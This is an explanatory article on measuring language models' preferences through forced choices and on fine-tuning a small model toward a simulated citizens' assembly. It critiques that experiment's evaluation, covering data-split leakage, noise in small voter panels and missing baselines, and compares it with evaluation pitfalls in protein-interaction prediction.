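# Fine-tuning language models toward target utilities: do the gains reach outcomes the model was not trained on?

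## How a language model's choices are turned into utilities

Fine-tuning toward target utilities is a method for changing which of two outcomes a language model picks when asked to choose. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and computes a probability for each word or fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used to compute those probabilities. A developer can bring the model's answers closer to a target's by training it on many pairs of outcomes, each labeled with the target's answer. The target may be the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly or a formula that sets how much risk to accept.

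Developers can't train a model on every pair of outcomes, because 500 outcomes already make 124,750 pairs and users will ask about outcomes that no developer wrote down. It therefore matters which untrained choices change when training changes others. Suppose training pushes a model toward picking a national carbon tax over most alternatives. The model might also start choosing a heat pump subsidy more often, even though the subsidy appears in no training question. If so, a few thousand examples could shift choices across a whole field of policy. Otherwise, training is closer to setting each choice separately.

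Telling these cases apart requires a way to measure choices. Much of the later work uses the method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two American universities.

### Asking for a choice

An outcome is a short text describing a possible state of the world. The group's list of 500 outcomes ranges from "You receive $10" and "You receive a kayak" to a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. Each forced choice puts two outcomes into a fixed prompt as observations about the world, labeled Option A and Option B. The prompt contains the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only the letter.

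The prompt doesn't say what the model should assume is already true when it considers an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a model that already takes cancer to be cured might rank the observation that cancer has been cured fairly low. They saw little distortion from this in practice, but it means utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

A single answer carries little information because chatbots usually draw each word at random according to the probabilities they compute. The group therefore gives the model each pair 20 times and records how often it chooses each outcome. With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, a researcher can instead read the scores that the model computes for "A" and "B". *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) does this for open-weight models and uses repeated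 sampling for commercial ones, whose internals are hidden.

Ten of the 20 questions list one outcome first and ten list the other first, because many models tend to favor one letter. A model that always answers "A" therefore chooses each outcome ten times, and averaging over both orders counts it as indifferent between the two.

Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for this interpretation. The first is a small example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was lowered to $1,000. It answered "A" regardless of order only when the two outcomes were close in value. The second is that, across many models, utilities fitted to order-averaged answers predicted further choices markedly better than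 utilities fitted without the averaging.

The group concludes that always picking one letter is a learned strategy for expressing indifference. The evidence is equally consistent with a small, constant pull toward "A", which involves no strategy and would also decide the answer only when the model is nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster's results are compatible with either explanation. In their tests, changes in presentation shifted how strongly a model favored an option, but this changed its choices only when it was nearly indifferent. Which explanation is right hardly matters for measurement. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, avoid the issue by randomizing the order of the options, then separately estimating and removing the pull toward one position. They found this pull to be large in several of their 20 models.

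### From choices to numbers

After the questioning, a researcher has a list of outcome pairs and percentages. The next step uses this list to place every outcome on a single scale.

Mazeika and colleagues use a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The mean μ says where the outcome sits on the scale, and the variance σ² says how much its value wobbles from one question to the next. On each question the model behaves as if it drew one value for each outcome and picked the larger. If the draws are independent, their difference is Gaussian too, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). Outcome x wins whenever that difference is above zero, which gives

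P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian: Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) about 0.98. Equal means give a coin flip. A wide gap gives near certainty, and large variances pull the prediction back toward 50%. Fitting means adjusting the μ's and σ's until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones. The fitted utility of an outcome is its estimated μ.

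In a made-up example with three outcomes, a model picks a kayak over $10 in 17 of 20 questions, and $5,000 over the kayak in 16 of 20. If every variance is 1, a simplification that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses, the denominator is √2, or about 1.41.

- Φ reaches 0.85 at 1.04, so the kayak must sit 1.04 × 1.41 = 1.47 above the $10.
- Φ reaches 0.80 at 0.84, so the $5,000 must sit 0.84 × 1.41 = 1.19 above the kayak.
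- Setting the $10 at 0 puts the kayak at 1.47 and the $5,000 at 2.66.

We can use the utilities to predict a choice the model has not yet been asked to make, such as $5,000 against $10. Their utilities differ by 2.66, and 2.66 / 1.41 is 1.88, so the model should choose the $5,000 Φ(1.88) = 97% of the time.

The variances matter when choices about one outcome are erratic. If the kayak's variance were 3 instead of 1, with the same means, its predicted share of wins against the $10 would drop from 85% to 77%. The prediction for $5,000 against $10 would not change, since that pair doesn't include the kayak.

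The zero point in this example is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every mean leaves every predicted choice the same, so a negative fitted utility does not mean that an outcome is bad. The predicted choices depend only on the differences between means, relative to the spread.

The Bradley–Terry model is the logistic variant of the same idea. Each outcome gets a single score θ, and

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(y) − θ(x)))

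With the tallies above, it predicts a 96% chance of picking $5,000 over $10, while Thurstone's model predicts 97%. For most purposes, the choice between the two models is a matter of convenience. Both are random utility models, which assume that every option has a hidden score, that noise is added to each score, and that the option with the higher total is chosen.

Buchanan and Foster show that language models turn internal scores into word probabilities using a random utility model of this logistic form. For a given prompt, the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on the gap between the scores of those two letters. This holds for any prompt by construction, but it does not guarantee that one number per outcome can account for the gaps across thousands of different prompts. That has to be tested empirically, and a model could fail badly.

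### Checking the fit

A fitting procedure returns numbers for any set of answers, even random ones. To test whether the numbers mean anything, researchers leave some comparisons out of the fitting and try to predict them. In the example, they would compute the scale and then ask the model to choose between $5,000 and $10. If it chose the $5,000 about 19 times out of 20, that would support the scale. If it usually chose the $10, the three choices would form a cycle, and no three numbers could match all of them.

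For the full set of 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues estimate a mean and a variance for each outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, from 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs. They first fit the utilities to a random set of pairs. Then they add pairs of outcomes that have close estimated means and few comparisons so far, and fit again. They always check the fit on randomly drawn pairs. A prediction counts as correct if the model more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

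GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out comparisons, compared with 50.3% for answers generated at random. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the test with seven newer models on four kinds of outcome, such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The average was 94.4% and the lowest result was 88.9%. These figures are high partly because random pairs tend to be easy. Comparing a horse with an asteroid strike, for example, tests very little, and a single scale is most likely to fail on close calls. A good fit also doesn't rule out finer structure, and Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, report evidence that a single ordering may not be enough.

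The held-out check measures whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. It does not test whether training has generalized, because the researcher only fits a utility to each outcome and does not train the language model. Both outcomes in a held-out comparison already have utilities fitted from other pairs. Thurstone's formula uses only those utilities, not the texts describing the outcomes, so it cannot provide a utility for an outcome that appears in no comparison.

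### What "utility" means here

Mazeika and colleagues use "utility" in its decision-theoretic sense. If an agent chooses between every pair of options and its choices never form a cycle, the options can be assigned numbers that reproduce those choices, and these numbers are called utilities. This sense of the word is unrelated to utilitarian ethics and leaves open whether the model wants anything. Wang and colleagues avoid questions about consciousness or pleasure by treating preferences as dispositions to choose.

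*Utility Engineering* goes further and describes models as having value systems of their own. Consistent choices alone do not establish that. Zhou and Ackerman told models that good work on an essay or a translation would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom of the model's own fitted ranking. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply telling the models to try hard improved the work in most cases, so they had room to do better. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews the stronger claim that such measurements detect something like pleasure and pain, and argues that existing tests do not adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgments or role-playing.

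Fitted utilities also depend on the form of the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats. One format was the forced choice, and another asked directly how much of one outcome was worth how much of another. The rankings agreed poorly across formats, with a reliability of 0.348 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was a small study from a research sprint, and its main analysis excluded three of the eight models because too many of their answers were unusable. Utilities are much more stable within the forced-choice format. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors or renamed the options. A change in fitted utilities is therefore safest to read as a change in answers to forced-choice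 questions.

### Training and testing

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on questions paired with desired answers, adjusting its parameters to make those answers more probable. For a forced choice, the desired answer can be one letter or, when the target is divided between the options, a split such as 70% "A" and 30% "B".

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the probabilities the model gave them before training.

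A train/test split sets aside some of the questions, often a fifth, before training and uses only those to score the result. For target utilities, the main score is agreement, the share of test questions on which the model picks the option the target prefers. A utility fit can be very accurate at predicting the model's held-out choices even when agreement is zero. This would happen if the model ranked all outcomes, with perfect consistency, in exactly the reverse of the target's order.

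A held-out question can be a new pairing of outcomes that both appeared in training. This happens, for example, when the training questions compare a kayak with $10 and a horse with $5,000, and a test question compares the kayak with $5,000.

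## Training a model toward a simulated citizens' assembly

Mazeika and colleagues measured language models' utilities and also tried to change them, by training a small chat model to answer forced choices the way a citizens' assembly would. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who meet to work through a contested public question. The researchers had found that existing models had political leanings and tended to value lives in some countries above lives in others, and they proposed an assembly's collective view as a better target.

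The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Its answers matched the assembly's on 73.2% of test questions before training and on 90.6% afterwards. The meaning of that gain depends on how the researchers produced the votes and which questions they held out for the test.

### Six voters per question

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with almost nine times as many parameters as the one in training, played every citizen in the assembly. For each question, the researchers drew six citizen profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a yearly household survey by the US Census Bureau. Each profile gave a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The researchers then made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal odds. Llama received each profile together with the question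 and answered as that person. If four of the six citizens voted for an outcome, its target probability was 4/6, or 67%.

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, written by the Center for AI Safety for a wider audience, describes the assembly as "a representative group of individuals". Mazeika and colleagues are more careful in the later version of the research paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where they list the use of language models as stand-ins for people among their limitations and call the experiment a proof of concept.

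The simulation also leaves out the evidence and debate that distinguish a real assembly from a poll. Each citizen votes alone and the votes are counted, although a diagram in the paper labels this step "Collect Preferences & Reach Consensus". Every question gets six new citizens, so the target is closer to thousands of tiny opinion polls than to the views of a standing assembly.

Panels this small can easily be politically unbalanced by chance. If a coin flip decides each citizen's party, only 31% of panels have three Democrats and three Republicans, and 22% have five or six members from one party. No citizen is an independent. Party is also unrelated to the rest of the profile, so a simulated rancher in Wyoming is as likely to be a Democrat as a Republican.

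The voters' instructions treat the parties differently. Democrats get the line "do not assume far left ideologies", while Republicans get "do not assume moderate ideologies". This moves the simulated Democrats toward the center and the simulated Republicans away from it, so the average vote is probably further right than it would be under matching instructions. The paper gives no reason for the difference, but it may have been meant to correct for a leftward lean in the model that played the voters.

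Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) use real people's judgments for a similar purpose. Their method starts with human raters, usually a convenience sample, and either trains only on a panel picked by lottery to meet demographic quotas or keeps every rater and weights each one by the chance of being picked.

### The training objective

Training minimizes how far the model's answers are from the votes plus how much the model has changed on unrelated text.

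For the votes, let p be the share of the six citizens who chose Option A. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that the model gives to the letters "A" and "B" after reading the question. The loss is

L_utility = average over training questions of [ −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B) ]

This loss is called cross-entropy with soft labels, "soft" because p can be a fraction. Suppose four of six citizens chose Option A. The loss is 0.84 if the model gives "A" a probability of 90%, and 0.69 if it gives both letters 50%. It reaches its minimum, 0.64, when the model gives "A" 67%, the share of citizens who chose it. Training therefore moves the model toward that share, whether it starts out overconfident or undecided.

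Training on the winner alone would push the language model toward certainty whether the vote was 4–2 or 6–0. Vote shares keep some information about how strongly the citizens favor an outcome, which Thurstone's model needs to space outcomes on the utility scale.

The second quantity involves hidden states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers on the way from the input text to the next word. For a text x, write h_l(x) for the hidden states at layer l of the model in training, and h⁰_l(x) for those of the original model. The penalty is

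L_LM = average over ordinary texts of [ Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − h⁰_l(x)‖² ]

that is, the squared distance between new and old hidden states, summed over all layers. The ordinary texts come from Magpie-Pro-300k, a general collection of instructions and responses. The group also froze the model's final step, which converts hidden states into scores for words. With that step fixed, a model whose hidden states for a text haven't changed will compute the same word probabilities for it as before. The group reports that the combination preserved the model's general performance, but gives no figures for this.

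The penalty could affect how widely the training generalizes. It discourages changes on ordinary requests but not on forced-choice questions, which favors a solution that takes effect only when a prompt looks like a forced choice. The penalty would not limit changes on a forced-choice question about an unfamiliar policy outcome, but it might limit them when a user asks for advice on the same policy.

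The group applied this objective to 373 outcomes, which form 69,378 possible pairs. It drew 12,746 questions from these pairs, trained the model on 10,196 of the questions for two passes, and kept the other 2,550 for the test.

### Agreement before and after

A test answer counts as correct if the model prefers the option that won the majority of the six votes. Accuracy on 2,550 questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so disagreements fell by nearly two thirds, from about 683 to about 240. The paper gives no margin of error, but with this many questions chance alone would move the higher figure by only about a percentage point in either direction, so training clearly had an effect.

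Some of the gain may have little to do with which outcomes the model favors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the pull toward one letter is stronger in smaller models, and in describing the test they don't say whether they averaged the model's answers over both orders of the options. If they didn't, training could have raised agreement just by weakening that pull.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the untrained model answers 30% of questions by letter alone and gets half of those right. On the other 70%, it responds to the outcomes and gets 83% right. Its total is 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 83% = 73%, about where the real model started. Without the letter habit, it would score 83% with no change in how it ranks outcomes, and that increase would be more than half of the reported gain. The paper doesn't report the untrained model's agreement after averaging over answer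 order, which would show how much of the actual gain came this way.

The larger Llama answered the same kind of forced choices when it played the citizens, so its votes could also have been biased toward "A" on close questions. If so, the smaller model could have increased its agreement with those votes by learning to favor "A" on the same questions.

### Ties and narrow majorities

Six voters can split 3–3, which leaves no majority for the test to use. The paper doesn't report what happened to such questions. A majority of six randomly drawn voters can also favor the option that most of the simulated population opposes.

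If 70% of all possible simulated citizens would choose a kayak over a horse, a panel of six gives the kayak at least four votes only 74% of the time. The panel ties in 19% of cases and chooses the horse in 7%. A model that had learned the population's view perfectly would always pick the kayak, so the test would mark it wrong whenever the panel had chosen the horse. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of support. Its last two columns give the highest expected agreement between such a model and the panel, depending on how the test handles ties.

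| Citizens who favor the option | Panel majority for it | Tie | Panel majority against it | Best agreement, ties settled by coin flip | Best agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% | 84% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | 0.1% | 99% | 99.9% |

If a coin flip settles ties, a panel of six voters is exactly as reliable as a panel of five.

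The ceiling on agreement in the real experiment depends on how lopsided the questions were, which the paper does not report. Many must have been easy, since almost any citizen would rather receive $500,000 than $10 and almost none would choose an asteroid strike. Others, especially on party politics, would split an evenly drawn panel in half. If the average ceiling was 92%, the trained model had almost nothing left to learn from the votes, but if it was 98%, most of the 240 remaining errors were real. The group could estimate the ceiling by drawing a second panel for each test question and checking how often the two panels agree.

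Noise in the labels makes the experiment look less successful than it was, because a correct answer counts as wrong when its label is wrong. If every question divided the population 80–20 and coin flips settled ties, a rise from 73.2% to 90.6% in agreement with the panels would correspond to a rise from about 76% to about 96% in agreement with the population's majority view.

The same noise does less harm in training. Because the loss is linear in p, random errors in the votes push the model too far in one direction about as often as in the other, so they tend to cancel. Each question has six votes and each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average, so roughly 330 votes bear on each outcome. A model can pool those votes if it learns something general about the outcome, but it has only six to learn from at a time if it stores each question separately.

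### Votes from a larger Llama

The voters and the trained model both come from Meta's Llama family. Training a small model on a larger one's answers, a standard technique called distillation, usually makes the small model more like the large one. The experiment may have been partly distillation. If so, the profiles added some variation to the votes, but the 8-billion-parameter model mostly learned how the larger Llama model ranks outcomes.

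The profiles do have an effect. When Mazeika and colleagues had language models play politicians, the utilities of a simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of a simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at only 0.13 with those of a simulated Donald Trump. But a model can infer much more about a person's views from a famous name than from an age, an occupation and a state. Adding up the votes of six citizens also tends to cancel whatever is particular to each profile, leaving what the citizens have in common, including the model that plays them.

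Having the larger Llama answer the same 2,550 questions without a profile would be a simple way to separate the two influences, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. If those answers matched the panels' majorities about 90% of the time, the trained model's score would be no evidence that it had learned anything about citizens.

This matters less for whether training generalizes than for which preferences the model ends up with. A larger model's ranking is a good target for studying how training on some outcomes affects choices about others. It may even be an easy target, because the two models probably learned from similar text, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of capable models tend to converge. Generalizing from actual citizens' votes to outcomes outside the training set could be harder.

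### The policy map

The group also looked for an effect outside the test questions. It had compiled 150 US policy proposals in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration, including one to abolish the federal death penalty. It fitted utilities over these policies for several language models and for politicians simulated by the larger Llama. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sets of utilities differ most, to reduce each set of 150 to a point on a two-dimensional map. The main direction carries 74% of the variation and runs from left to right politically.

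Most language models cluster together on this map, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign of left-leaning bias. The model trained on assembly votes moved away from the cluster, and they conclude that political bias is "visibly reduced".

The move is also some evidence against pure distillation, because a model that had merely copied the larger Llama should have ended up near that model's own point on the map. But the group doesn't report the distance between the two models, and the unequal instructions to Democrats and Republicans could by themselves have moved the votes away from the larger model's own views.

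The map could be the paper's most informative result on untrained outcomes. If none of the 150 policies was among the 373 training outcomes, training on one set of outcomes changed choices on another. The group describes the policies as a separate list but doesn't say whether any of them were also training outcomes, and it doesn't publish the 373. Its examples from its general pool of outcomes include a national carbon tax, so the training data may well have contained some policies.

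Even with no overlap, the map would show that the model's choices moved, but not whether they now match the assembly's, because the assembly itself isn't plotted. The paper also doesn't report how often the trained model agrees with assembly votes on these policies. Part of the shift could come from weaker preferences. A panel drawn evenly from both parties will often split near 50–50 on a divisive policy, and the soft-label loss then trains the model toward indifference. If that indifference spread to other policies, their utilities would bunch together and the model's point could drift toward the middle of the map. The model would then look more balanced even if it hadn't learned how the assembly ranks policies.

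### The claim of generalization

Mazeika and colleagues write in their abstract that aligning utilities with a citizens' assembly "generalizes to new scenarios". In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that it generalizes "robustly to scenarios beyond the training distribution". When they present the method, they call it "preliminary" and "a simple supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline".

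The modest wording fits the evidence better. Despite its title, *Utility Engineering* is mostly about measurement. Its attempt at control takes up about one of the ten pages of main text in the NeurIPS version, plus an appendix, and covers one method, one model and one target. The paper does not compare the method with a simpler one, or separate test questions about outcomes seen in training from those about new outcomes.

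Besides the test score and the policy map, the group cites a result from open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The group measured how often the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. This share fell by nearly a fifth, from 36.6% before training to 30.0% after, which the group describes as "mostly preserved". The measure compares the model's free answers with its own utilities, not with the assembly's preferences. The result suggests that training did not badly disconnect the model's free answers from its forced choices, but it does not show whether either moved toward the assembly on questions the model was not trained on.

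The claim therefore rests mainly on the 2,550 test questions, and how new they were depends on the way the group divided its data.

### How the questions were divided

Both versions of the paper describe how the data was divided only as an "80-20 train-test split". The group might have divided individual questions, pairs of outcomes, or the outcomes themselves. The text also doesn't specify whether the group drew the pairs at random or favored close calls, as it did when fitting utilities. The NeurIPS version links to a public repository of code and data, which may document the procedure.

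The 12,746 questions in this experiment almost certainly consist of 6,373 pairs of outcomes, each asked in both orders. To fit utilities for n outcomes, the group by default compares 2n log₂(n) pairs, which comes to 8,965 for its main list of 500. For 373 outcomes the formula gives 6,373 pairs, exactly half the number of questions.

If so, a careless split could put one order of a pair in the training data and the other in the test. The model might train on kayak against horse and then be tested on horse against kayak, where it would only have to remember which outcome had won and give the other letter. If the group shuffled all 12,746 questions and set a fifth aside, about 80% of the test questions, some 2,040, had the same pair in reverse order in the training data. And if both orders shared the same six votes, the model could also have learned chance results in those votes, such as a lucky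 win for the horse, and the ceilings in the table would no longer apply.

A careful split would keep the two orders of each pair together, putting 5,098 pairs (10,196 questions) in training and 1,275 pairs (2,550 questions) in the test. Shuffling single questions gives the same totals after rounding, so the published numbers fit both procedures.

Two passes through the data may be too few for an 8-billion-parameter model to memorize thousands of pairs. Agreement on the training questions far above the 90.6% test score would point to memorization, but the paper reports only the test score.

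Each outcome appears in about 55 training questions, so a random split leaves practically no outcome that appears only in the test, even if it keeps both orders of a pair together. Unless the group held out whole outcomes, which it doesn't mention doing, the 90.6% is at best a score on held-out pairs.

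## New pairs and new outcomes are different tests

Training may have covered both of the outcomes that a test question compares, only one of them, or neither. Suppose a model trains on questions about a kayak, a horse and $5,000. No training question compares the kayak with the $5,000, and none mentions an apartment or a pet parrot.

- Kayak against $5,000 is a both-seen question.
- Kayak against apartment is a one-seen question.
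- Apartment against parrot is a neither-seen question.

The model can answer a both-seen question by learning how highly the target ranks each training outcome and comparing the two in the question. For the apartment and the parrot, training helps only if something the model learned from kayaks, horses and money carries over to them. A score that pools all three kinds of question can't show whether that happened.

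### The same problem in biology

Biologists ran into this problem with programs that predict whether two proteins will bind. These programs learn from pairs that bind and pairs that don't. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted the test pairs by whether the training data contained both proteins, one or neither. They credit Vert, Yamanishi and others with noticing the issue earlier, but write that most researchers in biology and chemistry had overlooked it.

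They tested seven programs on yeast and human proteins, and all seven did best on both-seen pairs. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* (Ding, Tang and Guo, 2016) lists the scores. Each score is the chance that a program rates a random binding pair above a random non-binding pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the results on human proteins for two of the programs, both of which use standard machine-learning techniques.

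| Program and data | Both seen | One seen | Neither seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, original data | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine, adjusted data | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, original data | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Random forest, adjusted data | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The adjusted data help explain the gap. In the original lists, some proteins appear mostly in binding pairs and others mostly in non-binding pairs. A program can learn which group each protein belongs to and score well on new pairings of them, without learning anything about how two proteins fit together. Park and Marcotte built a second version of the data to suppress this cue. The support vector machine's score on both-seen pairs fell from 0.85 to 0.60, while its score on neither-seen pairs barely changed.

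The usual way of testing, a random split, hid these differences. When Park and Marcotte divided the pairs at random, over 99% of the test pairs were both-seen. But of the roughly 241 million possible pairs of human proteins, only 19.2% consist of two proteins that already appear in the well-established interaction data, while 49.2% include one such protein and 31.6% include none. Park and Marcotte therefore ask researchers to report a separate score for each kind of pair, though they say a random split may be fine for someone who only cares about proteins already in the data.

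The kind of test pair can change which program looks best. Li and Ilie (2017), in *SPRINT*, compared four programs on seven sets of human data. Ding and colleagues' program had the best average on both-seen pairs, but Li and Ilie's own program had the best average on the other two kinds. Similarly, a developer who compares ways of fine-tuning a language model only on both-seen questions could pick the one that does worse on new outcomes.

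The parallel with preferences isn't exact. Whether two proteins bind depends on how they fit together, so a program that learns one tendency per protein hasn't learned what determines binding. A utility, however, is one number per outcome, so a model that learned the right number for every training outcome would have learned the target's preferences among those outcomes. Its high score on both-seen questions would accurately reflect this, but would give no information about other outcomes.

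### Dividing the assembly data

In Mazeika and colleagues' citizens' assembly experiment, each of the 373 outcomes appears in about 55 training questions on average. If the researchers split the questions randomly between training and testing, both outcomes in practically all of the 2,550 test questions also appear in training questions.

Assuming that the group asked about each pair in both orders and kept both orders in the same part of the data split, each outcome appears in 34 pairs on average. An outcome with 34 pairs would be missing from training only if all 34 were in the fifth of the data set aside for testing. The chance of that is 0.2³⁴, or about 2 in a trillion trillion. For an outcome with only five pairs, the chance would be 1 in 3,125.

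To test a model on new outcomes, a researcher has to choose them before training and exclude every question that mentions them. Withholding 75 outcomes, about a fifth, leaves 298 for training and divides the 69,378 possible pairs as follows.

| Kind of pair | Calculation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes available for training | 298 × 297 / 2 | 44,253 | 63.8% |
| One withheld | 298 × 75 | 22,350 | 32.2% |
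| Both withheld | 75 × 74 / 2 | 2,775 | 4.0% |

The group probably used 6,373 pairs. In a random draw of that size, only about 255 pairs would consist of two withheld outcomes. But asking about all 2,775 possible pairs of withheld outcomes, in both orders and with six simulated votes per question, would take 33,300 votes, less than half of the 76,476 behind the original questions. The researcher should also draw extra training pairs from the remaining 298 outcomes. Otherwise the training set would shrink by about a third, and a weaker result could be due to having less data.

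The one-seen and neither-seen scores need to stay separate. Of the 25,125 pairs that include a withheld outcome, 89% also include a training outcome, so a combined score for "held-out outcomes" would mostly reflect one-seen pairs.

Neither-seen questions are rare in this dataset but would be the most common kind in practice. If users asked about 10,000 outcomes, including all 373 from the experiment, and every pair were equally likely, 0.14% of their questions would be both-seen, 7.2% one-seen and 92.7% neither-seen.

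### A baseline that never reads the text

A text-blind baseline shows how much of a score could come from learning each training outcome separately. It stores one number per outcome, fitted to the training votes, and predicts that the outcome with the higher number will win. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are baselines of this kind because neither uses an outcome's description.

A made-up example with five outcomes shows what it can and can't do. Six citizens vote on each of three training questions:

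- The kayak beats $10 by 5 votes to 1.
- The horse beats the kayak by 4 to 2.
- The $5,000 beats the horse by 4 to 2.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 5 to 1 give a gap of 1.61, and odds of 2 to 1 give a gap of 0.69. If the score of the $10 is set to 0, the kayak scores 1.61, the horse scores 2.30 and the $5,000 scores 3.00.

No citizen has compared the $5,000 with the kayak. The scores of the two outcomes differ by 1.39, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the baseline predicts that 80% of citizens would take the money. If most citizens do, the baseline has answered a both-seen question correctly using only arithmetic on the votes.

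The fifth outcome, a furnished apartment in New York City, appears in no training question, so the baseline has no score for it. A researcher could use the average of the other four scores, 1.73. The baseline would then predict that only 22% of citizens prefer the apartment to $5,000, although almost anyone would take the apartment. It would make the same prediction for a paper clip, an asteroid strike, or any other outcome missing from the training questions.

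When both outcomes are new, the baseline has nothing to compare and gets 50% on average. On one-seen questions it can do much better, because the seen outcome alone is informative. An outcome that beats 90% of all others will probably beat an unknown one too. More generally, if the seen outcome beats a share r of the others, the best guess is right with probability r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Averaged over r from 0 to 1, that comes to 75%.

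A text-blind predictor could therefore reach 75% on one-seen questions, if it had learned the training outcomes perfectly and the votes contained no noise. This makes one-seen questions hard to interpret, since a model's agreement on them could rise just from what it learned about the outcome it trained on. Only neither-seen questions remove this advantage. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes the same problem with "hub" proteins, which bind to many others. A program can learn that a hub usually binds, which raises its test score even when the hub's partner is new.

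Zhou and Ackerman did no fine-tuning, but their held-out checks show how well a predictor that doesn't use the outcomes' text can do on new pairs. They had 28 cases, one for each combination of model and subject, with 136 to 168 outcomes per case. In each case, they set aside 5% of the pairs (459 to 701) and fitted the utilities to a sample of the rest.

All 28 cases passed Zhou and Ackerman's 85% accuracy threshold. Average accuracy ranged from 92.1% for political policies to 98.6% for questions about saving members of different religions. The fitting procedure reached 92.1% without using the text of the policy descriptions.

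These figures aren't directly comparable with the 90.6% agreement in the assembly experiment, because Zhou and Ackerman predicted a model's own choices, which are probably more regular than the majority votes of six randomly drawn voters. The right comparison is a baseline fitted to the assembly's own training votes and scored on the same 2,550 test questions. Mazeika and colleagues don't report one, though an ordinary laptop could compute it in seconds.

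If a single ranking describes the votes well, the baseline should get most questions right, except those on which citizens are almost evenly divided. If a typical question divides citizens 80–20, the roughly 330 votes that bear on each outcome are enough to estimate its Bradley–Terry score with a standard error of about 0.14, while a 60–40 preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between two scores. If the baseline reached about 90% accuracy, the fine-tuned model's score would not be evidence that it had learned anything beyond 373 values.

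A language model can learn to recognize a particular sentence and to favor it or not, even though it reads outcomes as text and has no built-in slot for each one. Learning 373 such tendencies is a much smaller task than memorizing the answers to 10,196 questions.

### Training on a scrambled target

The text-blind baseline shows what is possible without reading. A second control tests whether the language model itself can raise its score by learning outcomes one at a time. The researcher gives it a target whose preferences have no connection to what the outcomes say:

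1. Fit utilities to the assembly's votes on all 373 outcomes.
2. Shuffle the utilities among the outcomes. The kayak might receive the utility of an asteroid strike, and the asteroid strike that of $500,000.
3. Use the shuffled utilities to generate new votes for every question.
4. Withhold 75 outcomes, train a fresh copy of the model on questions about the other 298, and score each kind of test question separately.

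The scrambled target is as consistent as the real one and has the same mix of easy and close questions. The only difference is that the text of one outcome gives no clue to the value of another. Before training, the model's choices should match the scrambled target about half the time.

Agreement on both-seen questions can still rise a long way, because the model can learn each training outcome's arbitrary value. Agreement on one-seen questions can rise toward 75%. Agreement on neither-seen questions should stay at 50%, because the training data contains no information about the withheld values. If it were reliably higher, the experiment would have a flaw, such as withheld outcomes appearing in the training questions.

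If the model reached 90% agreement with a scrambled target on both-seen pairs, then its 90.6% on the real target would not require any general learning. If it stayed near 50% after the same two passes through the data, learning values one by one would be too slow to explain the real result, and the model would have to be relying on something its training outcomes have in common. A score in between would be harder to interpret because the model has a head start on the real target. Its answers already matched the assembly's on 73.2% of questions before training.

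In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) ran a related control on six deep-learning programs. They randomly reassigned binding partners in the training data, which made the pairings biologically meaningless but kept each protein's number of partners about the same. They then tested the programs on real pairs. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and on some data it still reached 97%.

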